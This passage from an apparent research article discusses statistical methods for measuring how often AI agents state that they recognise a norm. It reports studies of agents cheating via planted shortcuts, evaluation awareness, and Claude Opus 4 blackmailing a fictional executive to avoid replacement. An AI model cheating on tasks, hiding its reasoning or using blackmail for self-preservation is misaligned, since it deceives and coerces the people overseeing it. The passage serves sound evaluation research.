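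To correct a rate for whole traces, researchers also need to measure the judge's errors on whole traces. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used a judge that labeled sentence-length segments of an agent's transcript as cheating or not, with an F1 score of 0.784 against human labels. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged segments that were flagged correctly, so it does not provide the two numbers needed for the correction. Small error rates per segment can also add up across a trace. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of segments and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one segment in 63% of traces with 100 segments.

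### How the definition changes the rate

Correcting a judge's errors requires a definition of the correct label. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 traces, all from cases where a misleading hint had changed a model's answer. A list of text patterns found an acknowledgment of the hint in 74.4% of the traces. Adding a panel of language models to review the traces that matched no pattern raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for signs that the hint had served as a reason for the answer and found them in 69.7%.

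The gap was largest for hints in which someone, such as a professor, suggested an answer. The patterns and panel together counted 97.3% of these traces, while Sonnet counted 53.9%. In a typical disputed trace, the model mentions that a professor suggested B, analyzes the problem and says that it also arrives at B. It clearly mentions the hint but presents the answer as the product of independent analysis.

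The choice of method also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve by the patterns and panel but seventh by Sonnet. The sample was so large that the 95% Wilson intervals for the two overall rates were each less than two percentage points wide, and they were far from overlapping. These intervals account for sampling error but not for uncertainty about what to count. Without human labels, the study could not determine how much of the disagreement was error and how much was a difference in definition.

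A plain search for mentions of the rule would be too lenient a test of stated recognition. Sonnet's standard would be too strict, because a trace can say that an action breaks a rule even if the rule doesn't influence what the agent does.

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison for agents that cheat. They gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the score on a public test but was useless on a hidden one. In one task, the same entities (such as users or devices) appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up part of the answer for each entity instead of predicting it. The study used three kinds of task, three dataset sizes and two prompts, one of which explicitly ruled out such shortcuts. Each agent attempted every combination ten times.

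Two language-model judges with access to the hidden-test scores both labeled 681 of the 1,258 runs as cheating. A third judge, Gemini 3 Flash, then classified what the agent had written in those runs. In 42.7% of them, the agent had identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy, and in another 16.6% it had explicitly questioned whether the method was valid, for a total of 59.3%. A further 33.0% contained only general concerns about whether the result would carry over to new data. Counting these, 92.4% of the runs showed at least some awareness.

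| Agent | Runs judged as cheating | Questioned the method | Named the shortcut or questioned the method | Any awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 118 | 34.7% | 78.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 132 | 20.5% | 51.5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88 | 19.3% | 73.9% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 106 | 17.9% | 41.5% | 93.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 108 | 7.4% | 49.1% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95 | 1.1% | 78.9% | 88.4% |
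| Kimi K2.5 | 34 | 0.0% | 20.6% | 41.2% |
| All agents | 681 | 16.6% | 59.3% | 92.4% |

The lowest of the three overall figures, 16.6%, is the closest to stated recognition. An agent that writes "the same users appear in both files, so I can look up their values" has noticed a fact about the data but hasn't said that using it would go against what the user wanted. This distinction matters for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which ranks first on naming the shortcut or questioning the method but questioned the method in only one of its 95 cheating runs. Some researchers avoid a single cutoff by having judges grade statements on a scale, such as the 0–3 scale for evaluation awareness.

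The prompt also affected what the agent stated. Prasad and colleagues compared 238 matched pairs of runs in which the same agent cheated on the same dataset under both prompts. With the prompt that ruled out shortcuts, the share of runs in which the agent questioned the method rose from 9.7% to 26.5%, and the share in which it presented the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%. A rate measured under one prompt may therefore be badly wrong for another, even when the agent cheats under both.

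Nobody measured the sensitivity or specificity of Gemini 3 Flash on these awareness labels, so there is no way to correct them for its errors. It was also one of the seven agents, and 28 of its 675 outputs contradicted themselves. The researchers compared 31 human labels with those of the first two judges, but only on whether an agent had cheated, and they deliberately chose difficult cases. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need a judge to identify cheating because it plants exploits that software can detect, such as a hidden file that contains the solution. A judge would still have to decide whether the agent stated that opening the file was against the rules.

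Like the 87 out of 98 in *Unfinished-Bench*, the awareness figures cover only runs that ended in a violation, so they could be far from the statement rate over all runs. Suppose an agent states the norm in 10 of 20 runs, and cheats in 1 of those 10 and in all of the other 10. Its statement rate is 50%, but only 1 of its 11 cheating runs (9%) contains the statement.

Prasad and colleagues generated a new dataset for each of the ten repetitions, so these were not repeated runs on one input either. The agents faced the same kind of task with different numbers, and apart from reruns of failed jobs, each agent saw each exact input once. The repetitions may be a good substitute for runs on one input if the numbers make little difference to what an agent writes, but the study did not test this. For any one input, a single trace that questioned the method would still leave an interval of 16% to 99%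 for the rate of questioning. Combining the traces to narrow that interval requires an assumption about how much the rate varies from input to input.

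## Combining samples within and across inputs

An investigator with 20 labeled traces from one input usually has to combine them into a single finding. The any rule counts the norm as recognized if it is stated in at least one trace, and the majority rule does so if it is stated in more than half. The average rule gives the share of traces in which the norm is stated. For the invented coding agent, with statements in 7 of 20 traces, the any rule gives "yes", the majority rule gives "no" and the average rule gives 35%.

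### Any, majority and average

If each run has probability p of containing the statement, the any rule gives "yes" after k runs with probability:

1 − (1 − p)^k

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) use this formula for the chance that a model succeeds at least once in k attempts. The any rule's result depends heavily on the number of runs. At a statement rate of 5%, it gives "yes" 5% of the time after one run, 64% after 20 and 99% after 100. Two teams could therefore report opposite findings about the same agent because one did more runs, so a "yes" or "no" from this rule means little unless the number of runs is also reported.

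The "any" rule is also sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the agent never states the norm, a judge with a specificity of 0.95 will still flag at least one of 20 traces 64% of the time. A person should therefore read the flagged traces before anyone reports a "yes".

This rule is suited to testing whether the model can produce the statement on this input at all. It is also useful when a company's agent will receive the same request thousands of times and the company wants to know whether a rare statement will ever appear. The formula assumes that runs are independent and have the same p, so Kazdan and colleagues exclude repeated attempts in which the model learns from earlier ones.

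By contrast, at a steady rate of 35%, the majority rule gives "yes" about 5% of the time after 20 runs and well under 1% of the time after 100. More runs make a "no" more likely, even though over a third of the traces contain the statement. The rule also treats rates of 2% and 49% alike but separates 49% from 51%. It is useful for guessing whether one new trace will contain the statement. At a rate of 35%, the best guess is "no", which will be wrong 35% of the time.

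The average rule estimates how often the model states the norm, but reaching a verdict also requires a threshold. Suppose a company wants to use a monitor that raises an alarm whenever a trace contains an admission of a violation, and it needs at least 80% of traces to contain one. The invented agent's Wilson interval is 18% to 57%, so the agent clearly falls short. If the company only wanted to know whether the rate was above 10%, the same 7 traces would support a "yes". Reporting the rate and its interval lets readers apply the thresholds that suit their purposes.

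### Voting on answers

Majority voting is well regarded in research on reasoning, largely because of a method called self-consistency. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. This raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, from 56.5% with one greedy solution to 74.4%. They argue that this works because correct lines of reasoning, even quite different ones, tend to end in the same answer more often than incorrect ones do.

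*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says voting works under either of two conditions. If more than half of the samples are correct, a large enough vote will almost certainly be correct. If fewer are correct, the right answer can still win as long as the wrong ones are scattered, for example when 30% of samples give the right answer and 7% give each of ten wrong ones. A yes-or-no label can't meet the second condition. If 35% of traces state the norm, the other 65% all count as "no", however little they have in common.

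In self-consistency, other runs can outvote a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, but a trace that leaves out a norm may contain no error to correct, because the model may simply have started on the work without mentioning the norm. Self-consistency also counts only the final answers and discards the reasoning, which is where a model would state that it recognized a norm.

The traces can still be evidence about whether an agent noticed the norm, but voting is a poor way to combine them. Suppose a judge flags 35% of traces from agents that noticed the norm and 5% of traces from agents that did not. Seven flagged traces in 20 would then be about 5,900 times as likely from an agent that noticed as from one that did not, while one flagged trace in 20 would be about 190 times as likely from an agent that did not notice. A majority vote gives "no" in both cases, and a rule that needs only one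 flagged trace gives "yes" in both, so each rule is wrong about one of the agents. Nobody has measured these percentages for a real agent, and they would differ for a more verbose one, but the number of flagged traces would still be more informative than either rule's verdict.

### Semantic entropy

Another way to combine samples is to measure how much their meaning varies. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped answers that imply each other, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They then computed entropy over the groups, using each group's share of the answers as its probability. They wanted to detect confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant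 (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (KRAS G12D).

The researchers scored the method by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the wording.

If the only groups are "states the norm" and "does not", semantic entropy adds no information to the statement rate. It is 0.65 at statement rates of both 35% and 65%, so unlike the rate, it doesn't show which group is larger.

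Low entropy does not show that an answer is correct either. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help when a model is systematically wrong, and later results support this. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an AUROC of only 0.58 for the method. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites an experiment with 15 samples per question in which semantic entropy scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on errors that every sample repeated. It argues that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent, which would worsen this weakness. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) uses low entropy to select answers for training, but has to assume explicitly that agreement tracks correctness.

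Agreement is still somewhat informative about answers. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks. With eight samples per mathematics question, agreement had an average AUROC of 0.79 for telling right answers from wrong ones, and the models' reported confidence had 0.81. Combining the two signals gave 0.84 with only two samples. But those tasks had known answers to check agreement against, and there is usually no such record of whether a model noticed a norm. If 20 traces all leave the norm out, the entropy is zero whether the model missed the norm or read it without mentioning it. The models that Zaman and Srivastava tested agreed in this way when they left out the black squares that had changed their answers.

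Farquhar and colleagues faced a similar problem when they applied semantic entropy to biographies written by GPT-4. A regenerated sentence might describe the person's family one time and profession the next, because the model was uncertain about the order of the facts, not the facts themselves. They therefore split each biography into separate claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and compared the model's repeated answers to each question.

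Traces also vary in subject, and a trace about file formats does not contradict one that mentions the user's instruction. A judge can allow for this by sorting traces into three categories: the model says the action would break the norm, says the norm permits it, or says neither. Suppose the coding agent says in 7 of its 20 traces that the labels are off limits. If it doesn't discuss the question in the other 13, the traces are compatible. If it says in the other 13 that the user allowed the labels, it has given contradictory accounts of its instructions. The statement rate and the entropy are the same in both cases, so researchers should also report the rate of contrary statements.

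### The same average from different inputs

Studies of agents usually cover many inputs, and very different patterns across those inputs can give the same average. Suppose every input in one set of 100 has a statement rate of 35%, while in another set of 100, 35 inputs have a rate of 100% and 65 have a rate of zero. Both sets average 35%, but two runs on the same input give different results 2 × 0.35 × 0.65 = 45.5% of the time in the first set and never in the second.

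One run per input cannot distinguish these sets, because both produce about 35 statements in 100 runs. Lee and colleagues' figure of 87 out of 98 has the same limitation.

Repeated runs make it possible to split the variation into two parts. If p̄ is the average rate, the variance of a single yes-or-no result from a randomly chosen input is p̄(1 − p̄), and:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) + variance of p(x)

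The average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) is the within-input variance, which comes from different draws on the same input. The variance of p(x) is the between-input variance, which comes from inputs having different rates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the same decomposition to test scores, where some questions are harder than others.

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the between-input variance divided by the total variance. It is 0 when every input has the same rate and 1 when every input has a rate of either 0 or 1.

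| Rates across inputs (average 35%) | Within-input variance | Between-input variance | ρ | Two runs on one input disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 35% | 0.2275 | 0 | 0 | 45.5% |
| Half at 10%, half at 60% | 0.1650 | 0.0625 | 0.27 | 33.0% |
| 35% of inputs at 100%, the rest at zero | 0 | 0.2275 | 1 | 0% |

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports ρ for whether agents answer correctly, with most agents run 64 times on each question. On GAIA, a test that requires reasoning and tools, ρ was 0.77 for GPT-5 with web search on the easiest questions and 0.30 for GPT-4o with web search on the hardest. On FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents, GPT-5 with search had the highest accuracy of eight systems but the lowest ρ, at 0.50, so an agent can be better on average and less predictable on a given question.

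Estimates of ρ from a few runs per input can be too high. Mustahsan and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions fell steadily from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64. They estimated the between-question variance from the spread of the observed averages, and with few runs much of that spread is due to chance. If all inputs had the same 35% rate and each had two runs, this method would give a ρ of about 0.33 when the true value is zero. Subtracting the within-input variance divided by the number of runs per input from the variance of the averages removes most of this bias.

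A low ρ also doesn't necessarily mean that runs disagree. Suppose half the inputs have a statement rate of 96% and half have a rate of 100%. Two runs on the same input would agree 96% of the time, but ρ would be only 0.02 because the inputs differ so little. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) avoids the intraclass correlation for this reason, since well-behaved agents often score near the maximum. It reports the typical spread of scores within a case and the probability that repeated runs get the same pass or fail. For stated recognition, the disagreement rate in the last column of the table serves the same purpose.

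### The beta-binomial model

Real inputs will rarely fall into two neat groups. The beta-binomial model assumes that their rates follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and that the number of statements on each input is binomial given its rate. The average rate is a/(a + b), and the intraclass correlation is:

ρ = 1 / (a + b + 1)

With an average of 35% and a ρ of 0.5, a is 0.35 and b is 0.65. About 29% of inputs would then have a statement rate below 5%, and about 6% would have a rate above 95%.

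A ρ of 0.5 is reasonable for examples. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) found that a beta distribution fits a model's accuracy on individual questions well when a is the model's average accuracy and b is one minus that average. Since a and b add up to one, ρ is 0.5. All the data came from tests of correctness, however, and the rates at which models state norms could be distributed differently.

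Kazdan and colleagues fit a and b by finding the values that make the observed counts most likely. For s statements in m runs on one input, the likelihood is:

C(m, s) × B(s + a, m − s + b) / B(a, b)

C(m, s) is the number of ways to choose s runs out of m, and B is the beta function. The researchers multiply these likelihoods across inputs, which may have different numbers of runs. Some inputs need at least two runs, because with only one run per input the likelihood depends on the average a/(a + b) but not on ρ.

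The fitted distribution can then improve the estimate for each input. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) does this for success rates on 57 problems, using the distribution fitted to all of them as the prior for each one. After s statements in m runs, the updated distribution for an input is Beta(a + s, b + m − s). For an input with a single run, the estimated rate works out as:

(1 − ρ) × average rate + ρ × result

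The result is 1 if the trace contains the statement and 0 if it does not. With an average of 35% and a ρ of 0.5, one trace with the statement raises the estimate for that input to 67.5%, and one trace without it lowers the estimate to 17.5%. With a ρ of 0.01, the estimates would be about 36% and 35%. How much an investigator can learn about an input from one trace therefore depends on how much inputs differ, and measuring that difference requires repeated runs on other, similar inputs.

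The model also predicts the share of inputs in a set that would satisfy the any rule. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) gives a closed-form formula for the chance of at least one success when success rates follow a beta distribution. With an average rate of 35% and a ρ of 0.5, 20 runs per input would produce at least one statement on about 75% of inputs. That share would be almost 100% if every input had a rate of 35%, and 35% if every input had a rate of either 0% or 100%. Doubling the runs to 40 would raise the share from 75% to only 80%, because most of the remaining inputs have very low rates.

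Kazdan and colleagues tested such predictions against 10,000 real samples per problem, and the beta-binomial model was more accurate than earlier methods. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) also fits a beta-binomial layer to ten samples per question in each configuration and uses it to predict the results of repeated attempts on other questions. But a beta distribution has only two parameters and can't represent every pattern. If a third of inputs never produced the statement, a third always did and a third did so half the time, the fitted curve would miss the cluster in the middle. A histogram of the rates for individual inputs would show it, given enough runs on each input.

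### What 1,000 runs are worth

Suppose researchers run an agent ten times on each of 100 inputs to estimate its average statement rate. They have 1,000 results, but ten runs on one input carry less information about the average than ten runs on ten different inputs. With n inputs and m runs on each, the variance of the estimated average is:

between-input variance / n + within-input variance / (n × m)

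Dividing this by the variance of n × m independent results gives the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,000 runs give about as much information as 1,000 / 5.5 = 182 independent runs. With an average rate of 35%, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points, compared with 3 points if all 1,000 runs were independent.

Further runs on the same 100 inputs would hardly help:

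| Runs per input | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 133 |
| 4 | 400 | 160 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 198 |

With a ρ of 0.5, the last column can never exceed 200, the number of inputs divided by ρ. Miller works through a similar case in which rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so ρ is one third. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the variance of the average by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

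Miller warns against treating all the runs as independent. One formula in Mustahsan and colleagues' paper makes this assumption. For GPT-4o with search on the 53 easiest GAIA questions, with 64 runs on each, it would give a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. The paper instead reports a margin of 8.7 points for this case, which agrees with a calculation based on the 53 question averages. A safe general method is to calculate a rate for each input and then treat those rates as the data.

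Inputs can also be related. If researchers write five scenarios and reword each one 20 times, the resulting 100 inputs may give little more information than five would. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation within each group of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. The same concern applies to BaitBench, whose runs all came from three kinds of task.

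### Adding inputs or adding runs

When the number of runs is fixed, spreading them over as many different inputs as possible gives the best estimate of an average. More inputs reduce the between-input part of the variance, while the within-input part depends only on the total number of runs. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example in which the between-input variance is five times the within-input variance. Four runs on each of 100 inputs then give a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs on each of 10.

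Following this literally would mean running every input once, but then researchers couldn't estimate ρ or distinguish a set where each input has a 35% rate from an all-or-nothing set. Two runs per input are enough for a rough estimate of ρ. If ρ is 0.5 and the total is 200 runs, running 100 inputs twice instead of 200 inputs once makes the standard error about 22% larger. Repeating only some of the inputs would increase it less.

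New inputs may also be expensive, since someone has to build a believable task with a norm in it. If creating an input costs c times as much as a run, the most efficient number of runs per input is:

√(c × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

If an input takes as much of the budget as 16 runs, this gives four runs per input when ρ is 0.5 and 12 when ρ is 0.1.

More runs are also the better choice for comparing two models or two prompts on the same inputs, such as when a team tests whether a new instruction raises the statement rate. Calculating the difference separately for each input cancels out anything about the input that affects both rates equally, so more of the remaining noise comes from the random draws. Sida Wang compared many pairs of models this way and found that run-to-run noise was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired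 comparison with one run per problem needed a difference of about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Pairing lowered this to 8 points, and pairing with averages over many runs lowered it to between 2 and 4.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce run-to-run noise. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions in one token, and its chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At a temperature of zero, it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs per question can't reduce it.

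A researcher who cares only about particular inputs should use all the runs on them. When studying one input on which an agent misbehaved, the variance between inputs is irrelevant, and runs on other inputs help only through a model such as the beta-binomial. For finding rare statements across a fixed set of inputs, Kazdan and colleagues suggest giving most of the runs to inputs that have produced few or no successes. Inputs with rates of 25% and 75% will both almost certainly produce a statement within 100 runs, so measuring those rates more precisely would add little. After such a search, dividing all the statements by all the runs would underestimate the average rate across inputs, because the inputs with low rates would count too heavily.

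## Resampling from inside a trace to test what a statement does

The obvious way to test whether stating a norm changes an agent's behavior is to compare runs in which the agent states the norm with runs in which it doesn't. Here is that comparison for the invented coding agent.

| | Used the labels | Did not use them | Share that used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace contains stated recognition | 4 | 3 | 57% |
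| Trace does not contain it | 8 | 5 | 62% |

The agent used the forbidden labels 4 percentage points less often when it stated the norm. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two rates is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For groups of 7 and 13 runs, the interval is roughly −50 to +41 points, which is compatible with a large effect in either direction. With 200 runs in the same proportions, it would still be −19 to +10 points. Narrowing it to five points on either side would take about 1,600 runs.

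### Why more runs would not settle it

Even a precise comparison could mislead, because runs with the statement may differ from the others before the statement appears. Suppose the agent starts 100 of 200 runs by looking for a shortcut and the other 100 by writing the program. An agent looking for a shortcut has more reason to think about the labels, so it is more likely both to mention that they are off limits and to use them.

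| How the trace starts | Used the labels, with the statement | Used the labels, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for a shortcut | 39 of 60 (65%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |
| Writing the program | 1 of 10 (10%) | 40 of 90 (44%) |
| All runs | 40 of 70 (57%) | 80 of 130 (62%) |

In both rows, the agent uses the labels about 35 points less often when it states the norm, but the difference almost disappears in the totals. The way the trace starts is a confounder, meaning it affects both the statement and the action. A researcher who knew about it could compare traces that start the same way, as the table does, but a trace may have many such features and nobody can list them all.

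There is a little evidence that the start of a trace can matter this much. A comment on *Why did my model do that?*, a post about diagnosing models' motives, describes a task in which the traces fell into two types, depending on the amount of "meta-reasoning" in the first few paragraphs. The model cheated in about 80% of one type and almost none of the other. This is one commenter's reading of someone else's data, so it is only suggestive.

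Confounding can also make a sentence look important when it isn't. When Macar and colleagues had a model screen job candidates, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time. Its causal effect was tiny, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) contains a real comparison of this kind, although it concerns recognizing a test, not a norm. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's email, where it could read that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. They instructed the model to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment, and ran it 500 times. It concluded that the situation was real in 21.4% of runs and blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of those. In the 64.8% of runs where it concluded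 that it was in an evaluation, it blackmailed him 6.5% of the time. (In the remaining runs it reached no conclusion.)

These percentages correspond to about 59 of 107 runs and 21 of 324, so chance can't explain the gap, but confounding might. Close reasoning about the emails could produce both doubts about their plausibility and reasons for restraint. If a trace is already heading toward blackmail, the plan's dependence on a real threat could lead the model to conclude that the threat is real. Anthropic's researchers caution that they cannot be sure what the model believed, since its stated reasoning may be unfaithful. The instruction may also have changed the model's behavior. Without it, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs in one version of the scenario and 96% in another, well above 55.1%.

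### Cutting a trace and regenerating the rest

In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues avoid much of this confounding by comparing continuations of the same partial trace. Suppose the twelfth sentence of one of the coding agent's traces is "The user said the test labels are off limits." A researcher keeps only the first eleven sentences and has the model write 100 continuations, then has it write another 100 with the twelfth sentence left in place. Both groups have the same input and the same first eleven sentences, so a difference in how often the agent uses the labels can't come from anything earlier in the trace.

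The model may write the same thing again after the cut, however, which would dilute the measured effect. Let r be the chance that a new continuation states the norm anyway, and assume that the new statement works just as well as the old one. Then:

rate with the sentence − rate after the cut = (1 − r) × (rate with the statement − rate without it)

If stating the norm lowers use of the labels by 40 points but the model restates it 80% of the time, the simple comparison would show a difference of only 8 points.

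Macar and colleagues therefore discard continuations that begin with a sentence too similar to the deleted one. They measure similarity with embeddings, which represent each sentence as a list of numbers so that sentences with related meanings get similar lists. They then define the importance of sentence Sᵢ as:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)]

Here p(A) is the distribution of outcomes with the sentence in place, A′ is the outcome after resampling, and Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ means that the replacement sentence differs in meaning from the original. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

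D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a)), summed over every outcome a

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. With two possible outcomes and natural logarithms, it is about 0.001 for a change from 60% to 62%, 0.003 for a change from 60% to 64%, and 0.23 for a change from 60% to 90%.

KL divergence can handle more than two outcomes, but it doesn't show the direction of a change. A fall from 60% to 56% also gives about 0.003. The direction is essential for a norm, because a statement could make an agent more careful or could be the start of an excuse. Macar and colleagues used a signed difference in rates for their job-candidate study, which had only yes and no outcomes. The same measure would suit the coding agent.

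### When the content comes back

The model may restate the deleted content several sentences later, so checking only the first new sentence is not enough. After each regeneration, Macar and colleagues search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one. If it is similar enough, they cut the trace just before it and regenerate again. They stop when the content no longer reappears or when they reach a maximum number of attempts.

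In the coding agent's trace, the first cut removes the twelfth sentence, but the eighteenth sentence of the new version might be "I should avoid the labels, as instructed." The researcher would then cut there and regenerate, and might find no further mention of the instruction. Resilience is the number of cuts needed before the content stops reappearing. If it reappears after each cut with the same probability r, the expected number of cuts is 1/(1 − r). Content that reappears 20% of the time therefore takes 1.25 cuts on average, and content that reappears 80% of the time takes five.

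The researchers then recalculate importance using only continuations from which the content is completely absent, and call the result counterfactual++ importance:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A)]

This fixes the dilution but can bring back some confounding, because it selects continuations by what happens after the cut. An agent that loses interest in the labels has no reason to mention them again, so the traces in which the norm never returns may include many in which the agent was never tempted. Removing the statement could then appear to reduce violations. One check would be to compare the results with those for all continuations after the first cut, which avoid this selection but dilute the effect.

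### Self-preservation in blackmail traces

Macar and colleagues applied the method to four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, in a version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario. For each model, they took 20 traces that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. A language-model judge sorted the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and a second judge labeled each sentence by its function.

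Statements of self-preservation in the traces, such as "My primary goal is survival," had little effect on the outcome, although a reader would naturally take them as the motive. They had the lowest resilience of any category in all four models, disappearing after about one to four interventions, and their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan had larger effects and were harder to remove. Inserting extra self-preservation sentences also made almost no difference to the blackmail rate.

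The simpler importance measure did not show this pattern and gave similar values for every category. The result is more striking because the judge was told to label planning sentences that emphasized survival as self-preservation. If planning sentences matter most, this rule should have made self-preservation look more important.

An effect of 0.003 is very small for this method. If two sets of 100 continuations had the same true rate, chance alone would produce an average KL divergence of about 0.01, unless that rate was near 0% or 100%. Values below 0.01 may mean that nearly all continuations ended the same way, which would leave little room for any sentence to change the outcome. Planning sentences had larger effects, though, which suggests there was some room.

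Macar and colleagues think the self-preservation statements are probably rationalizations written after the fact, but they don't claim to have shown that the models lacked such a motive. Deleting "My primary goal is survival" leaves the emails about the shutdown in the input, along with an instruction to consider what the situation implies for the model's ability to pursue its goals, so the threat could still influence the model. Choosing only traces that led to blackmail also limits the result. Anthropic measured a blackmail rate of 9% for Qwen3-235B in its main version of the scenario, so such traces may be unusual for that model, and a sentence that has no effect in them could still matter in runs that didn't end in blackmail.

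### Pasted sentences and the model's own

A quicker way to test a statement is to write it into the trace by hand and see how the model continues. Macar and colleagues call this an off-policy intervention if the model would not plausibly have written the sentence there. For an on-policy intervention, the researchers have the model generate a batch of possible next sentences from the preceding context and keep those with the intended meaning.

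The researchers compared on-policy and off-policy sentences that might deter the model, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. The off-policy sentences came from the researchers, other models' traces, and the same model's traces in other contexts. Sentences from each source had an average effect close to zero. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing.

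A judge also compared the text just before and after each insertion. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 11.4% of on-policy sentences and 24.5% to 27.6% of off-policy ones, carrying on as if nothing had been inserted. In one trace, the model had noted that only the executive could start the shutdown. The researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this," and the model went on to quote the email about his keycard and passcode. Macar and colleagues suggest in their conference slides that a model tends to ignore or overwrite text that doesn't fit its own reasoning.

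The on-policy sentences may have worked better partly because they were more specific, and not only because they were more natural. In the published examples, they sometimes respond to a particular idea, as in "However, that's speculative" after a far-fetched plan, whereas the pasted ones are often vague enough to fit anywhere. The advantage also varied by subject. On mathematics problems, the model ignored 32.3% of on-policy insertions but only 9.2% of handwritten ones, though the judge still rated the average local effect of the on-policy sentences as slightly larger.

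For the coding agent, pasting "But the user said the labels are off limits" into a trace could therefore lead a researcher to underestimate the effect of the agent's own statement. If the pasted sentence has no effect, the researcher should try an on-policy version before concluding that the statement doesn't matter.

Statements do affect behavior in some other settings. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a finding by Aranguri and Bloom that stated test awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on the safety benchmark FORTRESS. We therefore can't assume that statements about tests, let alone norms, have as small an effect as statements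 about self-preservation.

The exact content of a statement can matter too. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates remarks that the user is testing the model's abilities from remarks that the user is testing its boundaries. On FORTRESS, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often after the first kind. This is a correlation, but it is a reason not to treat all statements on a subject as interchangeable. "The labels are off limits" and "the labels are off limits, but nobody will check" both show that the model recognized the norm, but averaging over the two could hide opposite effects.

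### Influence that the trace never mentions

Removing a statement can't show how a norm affects traces that never state it. Macar and colleagues developed a method for such cases, transplant resampling, and tested it with hints. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with and without a wrong suggestion, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and collected 100 answers to each version. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the chance of the suggested answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

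They then placed the first sentence of that trace after the same question without the hint and generated 100 continuations. They did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end of the trace. The hint was no longer in the model's input, so it could influence the answer only through the copied text.

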